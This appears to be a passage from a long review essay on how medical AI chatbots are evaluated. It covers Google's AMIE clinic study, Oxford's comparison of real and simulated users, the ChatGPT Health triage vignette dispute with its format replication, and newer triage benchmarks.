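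The attempt to hide which answers were AMIE's only partly worked. The raters made a guess in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, against 50% expected by chance. All eight raters co-wrote the paper, and some had supervised patients' chats, though none rated a case they had supervised. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. These are good reasons for people with no stake in AMIE to run the next comparison, though they don't suggest that the ratings are wrong.

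### What patients and clinicians thought

Patients mostly rated the conversations favourably, and most said they would be happy to use AMIE again. In interviews with 20 of them, people liked the chance to organise their thoughts before a short appointment. Patients' questionnaire scores for attitude to AI in general rose after the chat and were still higher after the visit. But patients filled in the second questionnaire after the supervising doctor had spoken to them, so some of the improvement may be due to the doctor. Ratings were weaker on trust, and fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it came across as honest and trustworthy.

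Clinicians returned a survey for 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of these, they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Of the other 44, they found AMIE helpful for preparing in 33 (75%), and in 57% they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. Those 44 are fewer than half of all the visits, and the clinicians who did not reply may have found the transcript less useful.

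The ten clinicians who saw the most participants said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it checking what AMIE had gathered, and some felt they built rapport more quickly. Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), puts this in its headline, but ten interviews without a comparison group are weak evidence for it.

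It is still unknown whether AMIE saves time, as premise 2 requires. Some clinicians found it inefficient to read the transcript separately from their usual preparation, because they reviewed the same patient more than once. The study itself must have used more doctors' time than it saved, since a doctor supervised every chat. The supervisors thought AMIE was thorough and about as good as a resident, but they worried about its triage of urgent cases, about clinicians fixating on its suggestions, and about it worsening anxious patients' fears.

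### What carried over from the patient-actors

Several findings from the patient-actor study held up in the clinic. AMIE could question patients by text, produce a good differential diagnosis, and be polite enough that people wanted to use it again. This is evidence for premise 4, because these patients had no script and had not been told which facts mattered. Physicians rated AMIE's history-taking as inadequate in only a few cases, mostly because it asked too little about family history.

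AMIE's lead over doctors in diagnosis did not carry over to the clinic. This may be because the doctors were no longer confined to text chat and also had AMIE's transcript, the patients' records and the chance to examine people. The result therefore doesn't show that AMIE does worse with real patients than with actors. The clinic version also ran on a newer model, which makes the scores hard to compare directly.

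Physicians rated AMIE's conversations higher in the clinic than in the earlier study, which the researchers take as a sign that results with actors carry over to real patients. But real patients rated AMIE lower than the actors had, especially on trust. The clinic used a better model, which should have raised those scores, so the drop suggests that actors' ratings are a poor guide to how much patients will trust a system. One plausible reason is that an actor has no private medical history to protect. Trust matters for triage because people who doubt a chatbot may hold back embarrassing facts or ignore its advice to go to hospital.

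### Why the study cannot establish safe triage

The under-triage rate for emergencies is the share of emergencies that a system treats as less urgent than they are. Clinic staff had removed the emergencies before AMIE saw anyone, which left none, or almost none, from which to calculate a rate. A system that told all 98 people to keep their appointments would have had the same record. The researchers write in the preprint that AMIE's ability to handle emergencies in the real world "remains unstudied". They report no referrals to emergency care, which is mild evidence against over-triage, but only among people who already had an appointment within days.

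Physicians rated AMIE's plans as equally safe, but these ratings don't fill the gap either. A human had already triaged the patients, and no patient followed AMIE's plans.

The study had a single arm in which every patient used AMIE. Without a comparison group, it cannot show whether the chats led to earlier diagnoses, fewer tests or more worry. Every patient also had a supervising doctor, so the safety results reflect AMIE and the doctor together. Premise 5, that somebody catches the errors, was true in this study because the researchers paid someone to catch them.

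Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, who had no part in the study, raised the same objection in comments to Hits Radio. Because a doctor closely supervised every chat and spoke to the patient afterwards, she said, the study "cannot tell us how safe or effective this approach would be" without that oversight. She wants larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care and measure whether patients do better. The researchers largely agree, writing in the *Lancet* that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

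No randomised trial of AMIE appears to have reported results since. Such a trial would supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning some patients to chat with AMIE before their visit and others not to. But if it kept the same exclusions, it still could not show whether AMIE misses emergencies. Testing that would require AMIE to question people whom no clinician had yet screened, with a human ready to step in. The researchers name such testing as a condition for any autonomous role.

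## The Oxford experiment: simulated users against real people

AMIE's patients in Boston had a doctor watching the chat and an appointment already booked, but many people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have neither. A team led from the University of Oxford gave medical scenarios to 1,298 UK adults, most of whom had help from a language model, and then repeated the test with a language model in place of each person. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports both experiments, and the comparison is probably the most direct evidence so far on predictive validity.

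### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that begin at home, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five dispositions: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. The scenarios address the reader as the patient and include irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones.

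The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups chatted with a language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants said which service they needed and named the conditions on which they based that choice. The named conditions counted as correct if at least one was in the answer key.

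### From 95% to under 35%

The researchers first gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions. On average the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%.

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full text | Mentioned one when chatting with a participant | Chose the right disposition from the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
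| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Accuracy first dropped when the models had to get the facts from a person. They then mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of cases. The drop from those conversations to the participants' final answers was larger. Fewer than 34.5% of final answers contained a relevant condition, whichever model the participants used, so many people left out a relevant condition that the model had suggested.

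On average the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have done almost as well, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. In *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, the researchers add that people did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis.

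The scoring probably exaggerates the total loss somewhat. An answer needed only one correct condition to count, so longer lists had a better chance. Participants gave short lists, and a model answering alone may well have named more conditions. But the participants' low precision shows that list length can't be the whole explanation.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group's answers contained one. The control group was also more likely to name a red-flag condition. The groups did not differ significantly on dispositions. Fewer than 44.2% of the answers in each model group were right, and all four groups tended to under-triage. The disposition result matters more for triage, and it shows that the models neither helped nor clearly harmed. But the control group had a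 good public website to consult, and people in other countries may not.

### How people and models lost the facts

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person given the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

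People may not know when they have told a chatbot enough. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), an interview study of 15 people who use chatbots for health information, participants had to judge for themselves whether their wording was "good enough", and a few looked up terms elsewhere before typing them in.

Some Oxford participants asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. A question like that can lead the model to discuss stress rather than look for other causes. One participant seems to have held back information on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against it later.

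The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another advised a user in the UK to call an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

A striking example involves the same illness as the case of the woman with the headache. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly. The model was right to treat that as important. It was still wrong to tell the first person to lie down, because a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent care anyway, and it could have asked how the pain began.

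Thirty conversations are a small sample of the study's 1,800, and interpreting them involves judgement. When two raters assessed twelve of its transcripts for *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), one took a model's failure to reply as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

The second, larger loss also shows that the usual argument for letting a model ask first has a gap. When the model is the patient's only adviser, the argument also depends on the patient recognising good advice and acting on it.

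Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that step separately in a German trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. They asked 600 lay people to choose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care for a written case, then showed them advice and let them choose again. The cases came from real patients' own descriptions. Participants saw a finished page of advice, so they could not leave out details in a conversation. ChatGPT's advice did not improve their accuracy (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Advice from Ada, a symptom checker that uses structured questions, raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%.

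So people can use good advice, at least when they get it in a suitable form. ChatGPT's advice may also have been little better than their own judgement. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and lay people in 47.3% to 62.4%, so the ranges overlap.

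### The same test with a model playing the patient

For the simulated version, Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play every participant, using instructions adapted from a leading method for simulating medical conversations. They told the model that it was a patient with no medical knowledge and had to assess its symptoms from the scenario with help from an AI model. They also told it not to reveal that it was working from a scenario or invent symptoms, and threatened an unspecified penalty if it did. It had to use lay language and keep its messages reasonably short.

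The simulated patient then chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ until it answered the two questions. Ten runs of each scenario with each model produced 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, against under 34.5% for real people using the same models. They chose the right disposition in 57.3%, against 43.0% for the study's human participants overall. The models scored almost exactly the same on disposition when they read the scenarios themselves, as if the simulated conversation had not reduced accuracy.

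The instructions given to the simulated users may explain the difference. They did not ask GPT-4o to forget a symptom, ask a leading question or misread the reply. Telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge also does not remove that knowledge. Because GPT-4o wrote the simulated users' messages and also gave the final answers, it could recognise a good suggestion in a way that the human participants could not.

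The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the ten runs got the disposition either all right or all wrong, whereas real people given the same scenario and model disagreed with one another. Ten runs that always agree provide little more evidence than one, so the number of simulated conversations can overstate the evidence for safety.

### What a slope near zero means

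An average that is too high need not make a simulation useless. If simulated patients always scored 20 points above real ones, a developer could subtract 20. So Bean and colleagues also asked whether the scenarios that went well with simulated patients were the ones that went well with real people. For each model they plotted the ten scenarios, with simulated accuracy across and human accuracy up, and fitted a straight line:

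human accuracy = *a* + *b* × simulated accuracy

The slope *b* is the average number of points by which human accuracy rises for each extra point of simulated accuracy. If simulated scores matched human ones exactly, *a* would be 0 and *b* would be 1. If the simulation were always 20 points too optimistic, *b* would still be 1, but *a* would be −20. If *b* were 0, the predicted human accuracy would be the same for every simulated score.

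| Model that gave the advice | Slope for dispositions | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Simulated users' scores for identifying relevant conditions did not predict which scenarios real people would struggle with. A developer who used those scores to choose which scenarios to improve first would have done about as well choosing at random.

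The disposition slopes are harder to interpret, because all-or-nothing simulated scores flatten the line. Suppose real people were right 30% of the time in scenarios that the simulated patients always failed, and 60% of the time in those they always passed. The simulation would have sorted the scenarios perfectly into harder and easier ones, yet the slope would be only 0.3. The simulation could therefore be useful for rough sorting even with slopes of 0.20 to 0.33. The slopes could also mean very little, since two of the three are hard to distinguish from zero.

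Each line is fitted to only ten points, so the uncertainty is wide. The results rule out a one-to-one relationship between simulated and human scores, but not a modest one. They also compare scores across scenarios rather than across systems, so simulated patients might still show which of two chatbots real people would do better with. Three models are too few to tell.

Exam questions were no better at predicting how participants would do. On 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20% in the experiment.

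### How far the result reaches

The participants were not ill, an objection that The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) raises. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that people reading a scenario do not feel the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Someone in pain has more reason to read a reply carefully than someone earning £2.25 for a survey, and can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover. But the participants, like patient-actors, had the important facts in writing, so it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. This problem affects the comparison with the control group less, because both groups worked from the same scenarios.

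The Boston results suggest that at least the first loss can be smaller when the model interviews the patient. However, the patients who used AMIE were confident with computers, and a clinician had to interpret AMIE's list.

The experiment used only ten scenarios. The doctors chose common conditions and refined each text until the right disposition was clear, so results might differ for rare illnesses and for borderline cases, which make up most of the hard decisions in triage.

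### Better simulated users

The simulated half of the experiment tested one short set of instructions, so it does not show that every simulated patient would fail. Testers have since built more elaborate ones, and the evidence on them is mixed.

The fullest comparison with real people is still the customer-service study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. It scores simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour, results and ratings match those of people. The best simulator reached 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators tended to give all their information at the start. When the system made a mistake, they adjusted without complaint, whereas people objected. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, so waiting for stronger models may not solve the problem. Four models trained specifically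 to imitate people or simulate users scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

Applying a fixed discount to scores from simulated users would not correct them either. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another study outside medicine, compared simulated users with US participants. Systems scored too low with simulated users on the hardest tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones.

Developers of medical simulators have added some of the behaviour that the Oxford instructions lacked. The simulator in *Think Like a Doctor* gives deliberately vague answers. Three physicians compared its replies with those of an older simulator in 41 conversations, and preferred the vague one in 46.3% and the older one in 24.4%. This is modest evidence of face validity. The physicians who reviewed *GPAgentBench-2K* also checked that its disoriented patients stayed disoriented throughout.

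*TeleMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of online consultations, checks that its simulated patients' replies agree with the case record and that the patients complete a planned list of disclosures, questions and corrections. These checks keep the test fair because every system gets the same patient. But the Oxford participants often left out information, so a simulator that reliably completes its disclosures differs from them in the most important respect.

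A counselling simulator in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) comes closer to real behaviour. The paper compares how often the simulated client took various kinds of action with how often real clients did, using a measure on which 0 is a perfect match. The simulator scored 0.839, against 3.546 for a rival. The paper still uses it only to compare counselling methods with each other, and does not treat the results as direct evidence of effectiveness with real clients. That limit is sensible, although Oxford's results give some reason to check even the comparisons.

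No medical study appears to have repeated the Oxford comparison with a better simulator. Doing so would not require new participants, because the scenarios and transcripts are public. As long as the same three models remain available, a developer could test them with a new simulated patient on the same ten scenarios and see whether the slopes rise.

### Newer models and new trials

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since. They expected newer models to know more but were unsure whether people would benefit more from using them. Better knowledge would do little about either loss, since the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but better questions and clearer answers might help.

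Tests without real people suggest that newer models still tend to give advice before asking questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that open with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it." from someone who may have a blood clot. In July 2026 they tested three models on these cases, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply already included self-care advice. But when the opening message was "chest hurt", all three models began with emergency warning signs, so the problem was worst when the complaint sounded harmless.

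A short instruction to ask questions first stopped the models from giving early advice in all 12 runs, but it did not reliably make them ask the right question. In one case, a patient who was vomiting had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. This was the decisive fact, but even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. Each case ran once per model, and the cases were chosen to demonstrate the problem, so the results do not measure how often it happens.

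Google's researchers have tested chatbots that ask questions on people with real health concerns. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an ordinary chatbot's first reply contained no question in 90.1% of conversations, compared with 4.2% for a version designed to seek context. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 802 US adults to a structured assistant for preparing for a doctor's appointment or to a plain chatbot built on the same model. Clinicians and users both rated the structured assistant higher, but their ratings did not correlate significantly, which is a reason not to use patient satisfaction as a substitute for quality. The study did not measure whether people chose the right disposition.

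Two trials should provide more evidence on that. The first, listed by Syfrah (2025), enrolled 6,360 people in China to compare the DeepSeek models with a search engine on 48 written cases, 12 at each of four levels of urgency. It finished in July 2025, but the researchers registered it only in November, and the entry gives no results. The second, at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, targets the two Oxford losses. According to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, it began recruiting 220 people in July 2026 and is due to finish in July 2027. One group uses a version of GPT-4o that has to ask questions before suggesting anything, then list the possible conditions, how likely each one is and where to seek care. The other group uses the ordinary version. Because both groups use GPT-4o, the trial can show how much of the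 problem comes from the way the model talks to people, but not how well people would do with the models they use now.

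## ChatGPT Health, written cases and the effect of the answer format

The models in the Oxford study chose the right disposition only 56% of the time even when they read the whole scenario, so patients' omissions cannot explain every triage error. Vignettes test the choice of disposition separately from the conversation with the patient. The best-known test of this kind examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, partly to recommend how urgently people should follow up with a clinician. Researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The figure drew wide press coverage and started a dispute about how much of it was due to the product and how much to the way the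 researchers had asked their questions.

### Sixty vignettes in sixteen variants

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians independently assigned each of the 60 vignettes to one of four levels of urgency:

- A: monitor at home
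- B: see a doctor within the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

For half of the vignettes they settled on a single correct level. For the other half they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

Each vignette had 16 variants, which differed in whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether there was an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, and whether the text included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. That made 960 responses, each in a new conversation. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and to give a short explanation, one letter and a confidence score, so it had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

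On the vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the scale, with 93% of responses correct at level B and 77% at level C. It over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses (65%), usually by suggesting a scheduled appointment and never by sending them to the emergency department. It under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), always to level C.

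Some of the over-triage is debatable. One vignette described a 24-year-old man with a three-day sore throat. When it included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health told him to stay at home in all 16 variants. Without the test result, it told him to see a doctor within 48 hours in 13 of 16. The physicians had marked both versions as home care, but a patient who has not been tested has more reason to see a doctor than one who has tested negative.

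### Four vignettes behind the 52%

The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, each in 16 variants. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The asthma vignettes accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other five came from the version of the ketoacidosis case that included laboratory results.

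The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who was still wheezing after using his rescue inhaler four times. In one response, ChatGPT Health pointed out that his carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that he was not breathing well enough. It then discounted this, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

In a supplementary test of textbook cases of stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. That is plausible, but asthma and ketoacidosis are limited evidence for a general rule.

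The headline rate also depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers count. Adding the textbook cases would lower it from 52% to about one in six. Leaving out asthma would lower it to 5 of 32, or 16%. A referee made a similar criticism in the journal's *Peer Review File* and added that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if the variants barely change the answer. Race and sex had no significant effect, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a difference that matters to patients.

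In vignettes with two acceptable levels, the misleading remarks caused more responses to move to a different level (13%, up from 3%). About half of all shifts were towards less urgent care. Where both C and D were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent C 73% of the time.

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis-line banner when someone describes suicidal thoughts, but it did so in only 4 of 14 vignettes on the subject. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this possibly the most serious failure. For one vignette, the banner appeared in all 16 variants when the vignette gave only symptoms, and in none when it also gave normal test results. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. Having to answer with a letter is unlikely to have caused these failures, because the banner is separate from the model's reply.

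### OpenAI's objection

An OpenAI spokesperson, Brianna Bower, called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for triage decisions based on one message. The company added that access was limited at the time and that it was still improving the product.

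The objection accurately describes the prompt, which barred the model from asking questions. One referee had suggested letting the model answer freely and then sorting its answers into triage levels. The researchers still required a letter as the answer because this made scoring reproducible, but they listed the requirement as a limitation and confirmed that they had tried no other prompt.

They also argued that 52% was probably a lower bound on the real error rate, because their vignettes were complete and well organised and ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with the partial accounts that real people give. But a chatbot that can ask questions may recover some of the missing details. Their own results also don't show that emergencies are harder to recognise with less information. ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 47% of responses when it had only symptoms and history, and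 in 56% when it also had test results and vital signs, a difference that was not significant.

In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article for American family physicians, Lin agrees with OpenAI that asking questions is crucial but concludes that chatbots need to get much better at it. The journal's editors had asked for data on actual use, which the Mount Sinai team did not have. OpenAI is better placed to supply them.

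### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney tested how much the prompt matters. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes in their plain variant, with no misleading remark and no obstacle to care.

The original prompt differs from ordinary use in both the wording of the case and the answer format, so the researchers varied the two separately. They asked a language model to rewrite each vignette as a patient might type it, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked all 60 rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. The researchers then either asked the tested model to answer with a letter or let it reply in prose, which gave four formats with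 the same clinical facts.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's words | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's words | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but under-triage of emergencies tripled between the original prompt and the version closest to how people use a chatbot. Each rate comes from at most 48 answers to four vignettes, so the size of the change matters more than the exact percentages.

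### Same-day advice on a scale without "today"

A prose answer has to be converted into a letter before it can be scored. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models as judges, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore advice that applied only under certain conditions.

In the ketoacidosis vignette without laboratory results, for example, the models typically answered in prose that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check his glucose and ketones (acids that build up in the blood) immediately. They told him to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check them. The Mount Sinai scale has no level for this advice, because C means within 24 to 48 hours and D means now. The judges mostly scored it as C, which counted as under-triage. Across the four emergency vignettes, every prose answer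 they marked as under-triage was a C.

When the same patient message ended with a request for a single letter, the models chose D for this case in all 12 answers. "Today" falls between two urgency levels, and in this case the models chose the more urgent one, while the judges assigned it to the less urgent one.

Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers wrote their own asthma scenario and ran it 25 times in each format. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of the 25 runs when it answered with a letter and in all 25 when it answered in prose. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 4 runs with a letter and all 25 in prose, and Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and all 25. Two Claude models from Anthropic were right every time in both formats.

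An earlier version of the paper argued from that experiment that natural conversation improves triage. The results with the original vignettes showed the opposite, so the researchers withdrew the general claim. They now argue that the format can raise or lower the score, which their evidence supports much better.

The effect of the answer format is just as inconsistent in smaller models. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tested models that anyone can download and run, and found that multiple choice made two of them more accurate and the smallest less accurate. Changing which letter stood for which triage level made the smallest model as accurate as it had been when answering in prose, so at least part of its difficulty with multiple choice came from the letters rather than the medicine.

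The four-format experiment can't show exactly how much of the gap is due to scoring, because each format produced a new answer and a model may have given different advice when it had to pick a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### What the replication leaves standing

ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region, so the replication tested general models through the developers' programming interfaces. When the Mount Sinai team tested ChatGPT Health, it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. The replication therefore can't show what ChatGPT Health would have scored in another format.

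The asthma case suggests that the answer format does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. With the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department in all 12 answers. With the same vignette and format, ChatGPT Health told him to wait for a doctor's appointment in 13 of 16 variants, including the plain one. The most likely explanation is that the product, or the model behind it, was worse at this case.

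Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose comparing their results with ChatGPT Health's answers to the plain variants alone, where it made one error in four (25%). This comparison makes the product look better than it should, because on the asthma vignette without measurements, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in only one of 16 variants, which happened to be the plain one.

The four-format experiment also left out the misleading remarks, which can strongly affect a model's advice. In a separate run of the original prompts for the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a remark, but in only one of the eight with one. GPT-5.2 correctly recommended it in all 16. People often consult a chatbot after a friend or relative has given an opinion, so variants without a remark probably overstate the safety of some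 models.

### Why a vignette can err in either direction

A test with written cases can make a system look more dangerous than it is in use. Of the models' prose answers, 60% made the advice conditional on information the model did not have, and 37% included at least one question for the patient. In ordinary use the patient could reply and the model could revise its advice, but a single-message test scores the first reply as the final decision.

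The answer key can also be wrong or disputed. Medical Economics reports that Ramaswamy said any doctor would send the asthma patient to the emergency room. The physician who audited a sample of answers for the Sydney team did not think an emergency visit was the only defensible choice for the version without measurements. The original label has more support, because three physicians working from guidelines outweigh one physician's opinion. But the two asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33 errors, so a dispute over either makes the 52% less certain.

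The same auditor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as clinically safe, including two that told patients in the emergency vignettes to be seen the same day. That judgement assumes the patient will follow the whole answer. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" works for someone who owns a meter, uses it and understands the result. The Oxford participants often failed to pass on much simpler advice, so conditional instructions may well work less well in practice than a physician reading them would expect.

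Another reason vignettes can overstate safety is that their writers have already picked out the facts that matter. ChatGPT Health was very good at textbook emergencies presented this way. Some biases in the Mount Sinai result make the product look worse and others make it look better, so you can't estimate real-world harm by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Scores for newer models

Later vignette tests have mostly found lower rates of emergency under-triage, though they used different cases and scales.

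*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gave the chatbots full descriptions of psychiatric cases and had them choose one of four triage levels. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026), six models answered in Chinese prose, and urologists sorted the replies into emergency care, an outpatient visit or home observation. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots, and respiratory physicians scored the prose answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

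| Test | Emergencies | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 28 psychiatric vignettes | Letter | 5.5% across 15 chatbots |
| Cai and colleagues | 25 urological vignettes | Prose | 0% to 6.7%, depending on the model |
| Xiao and colleagues | 50 respiratory questions | Prose | ChatGPT-5.5 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16%, Grok 4.1 22% |

The respiratory study is the closest of the three to the Mount Sinai asthma cases, and its results are the worst. Its five-level scale includes a level for same-day assessment, so the physicians did not have to put advice to be seen today in a more or less urgent level. They scored only the advice that applied to symptoms the patient had mentioned. Most errors were still by a single level. Only 1, 3 and 5 of the 50 high-risk answers, in the table's order, were under-triaged by more than one level. ChatGPT-5.5's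 under-triage rate of 8% can't be compared directly with ChatGPT Health's 52%, but it suggests that a rate of one in two is not typical of current chatbots.

The respiratory study also repeated every question about ten days later. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94% of them and Grok 4.1 to 85%. Consistency is useful only if the answers are right. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a test with Japanese vignettes, found that a model kept under-triaging red-flag cases even with settings that made its answers more reproducible.

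Cai and colleagues ran each vignette three times and counted an emergency as missed if any of the three answers failed to send the patient to the emergency department. This stricter measure is sensible because a patient usually gets one answer, not the average of three. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 3 of 25 emergencies, Kimi 3.0 missed 1, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, missed none. The models were much less reliable on mild cases, recognising between 52% and 88% of those that could be watched at home.

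The chatbots in the psychiatric test mostly over-triaged, whereas ChatGPT Health became notorious for under-triage. Over-triage made up 97% of the chatbots' 786 errors, and they placed only 20% of intermediate cases at the right level. They stated high confidence on all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, so their confidence did not help identify those errors. Some of the other errors may reflect the difficulty of the cases. When 50 clinicians rated the same vignettes, two clinicians rating the same case agreed on the level only 63% of the time.

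All three tests gave the models one message and scored the first reply, so they barely test premise 4, the model's ability to question a patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, so that the model can ask questions without another language model improvising the replies. They consider it the most important experiment missing from this research, including their own.

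## Simulated patients built to expose failures

The Oxford experiment showed that patients played by a model can be poor predictors of how real people will do. They can still be good for finding faults, because this doesn't require typical patients. Testers can make them vague, forgetful or stubborn on purpose and read the conversations that go wrong.

### Taking facts out of a headache history

In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026), of Imperial College London, built 1,000 headache consultations to test what models do when important facts are missing.

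1. A program picked one of 33 headache and facial pain diagnoses, with an equal chance for each.
2. It set the facts that the diagnosis requires under the international classification of headaches, such as how long attacks last, and filled in other details at random.
3. It gave the patient a manner of speaking, which varied in seven respects, including how talkative and forgetful the patient was.
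4. A scripted doctor asked questions in fixed wording. A language model answered as the patient, and a second model checked the answers for invented symptoms.
5. The program left out part of the consultation. The fullest transcripts covered 40 clinical features and the sparsest covered eight, or 20%.

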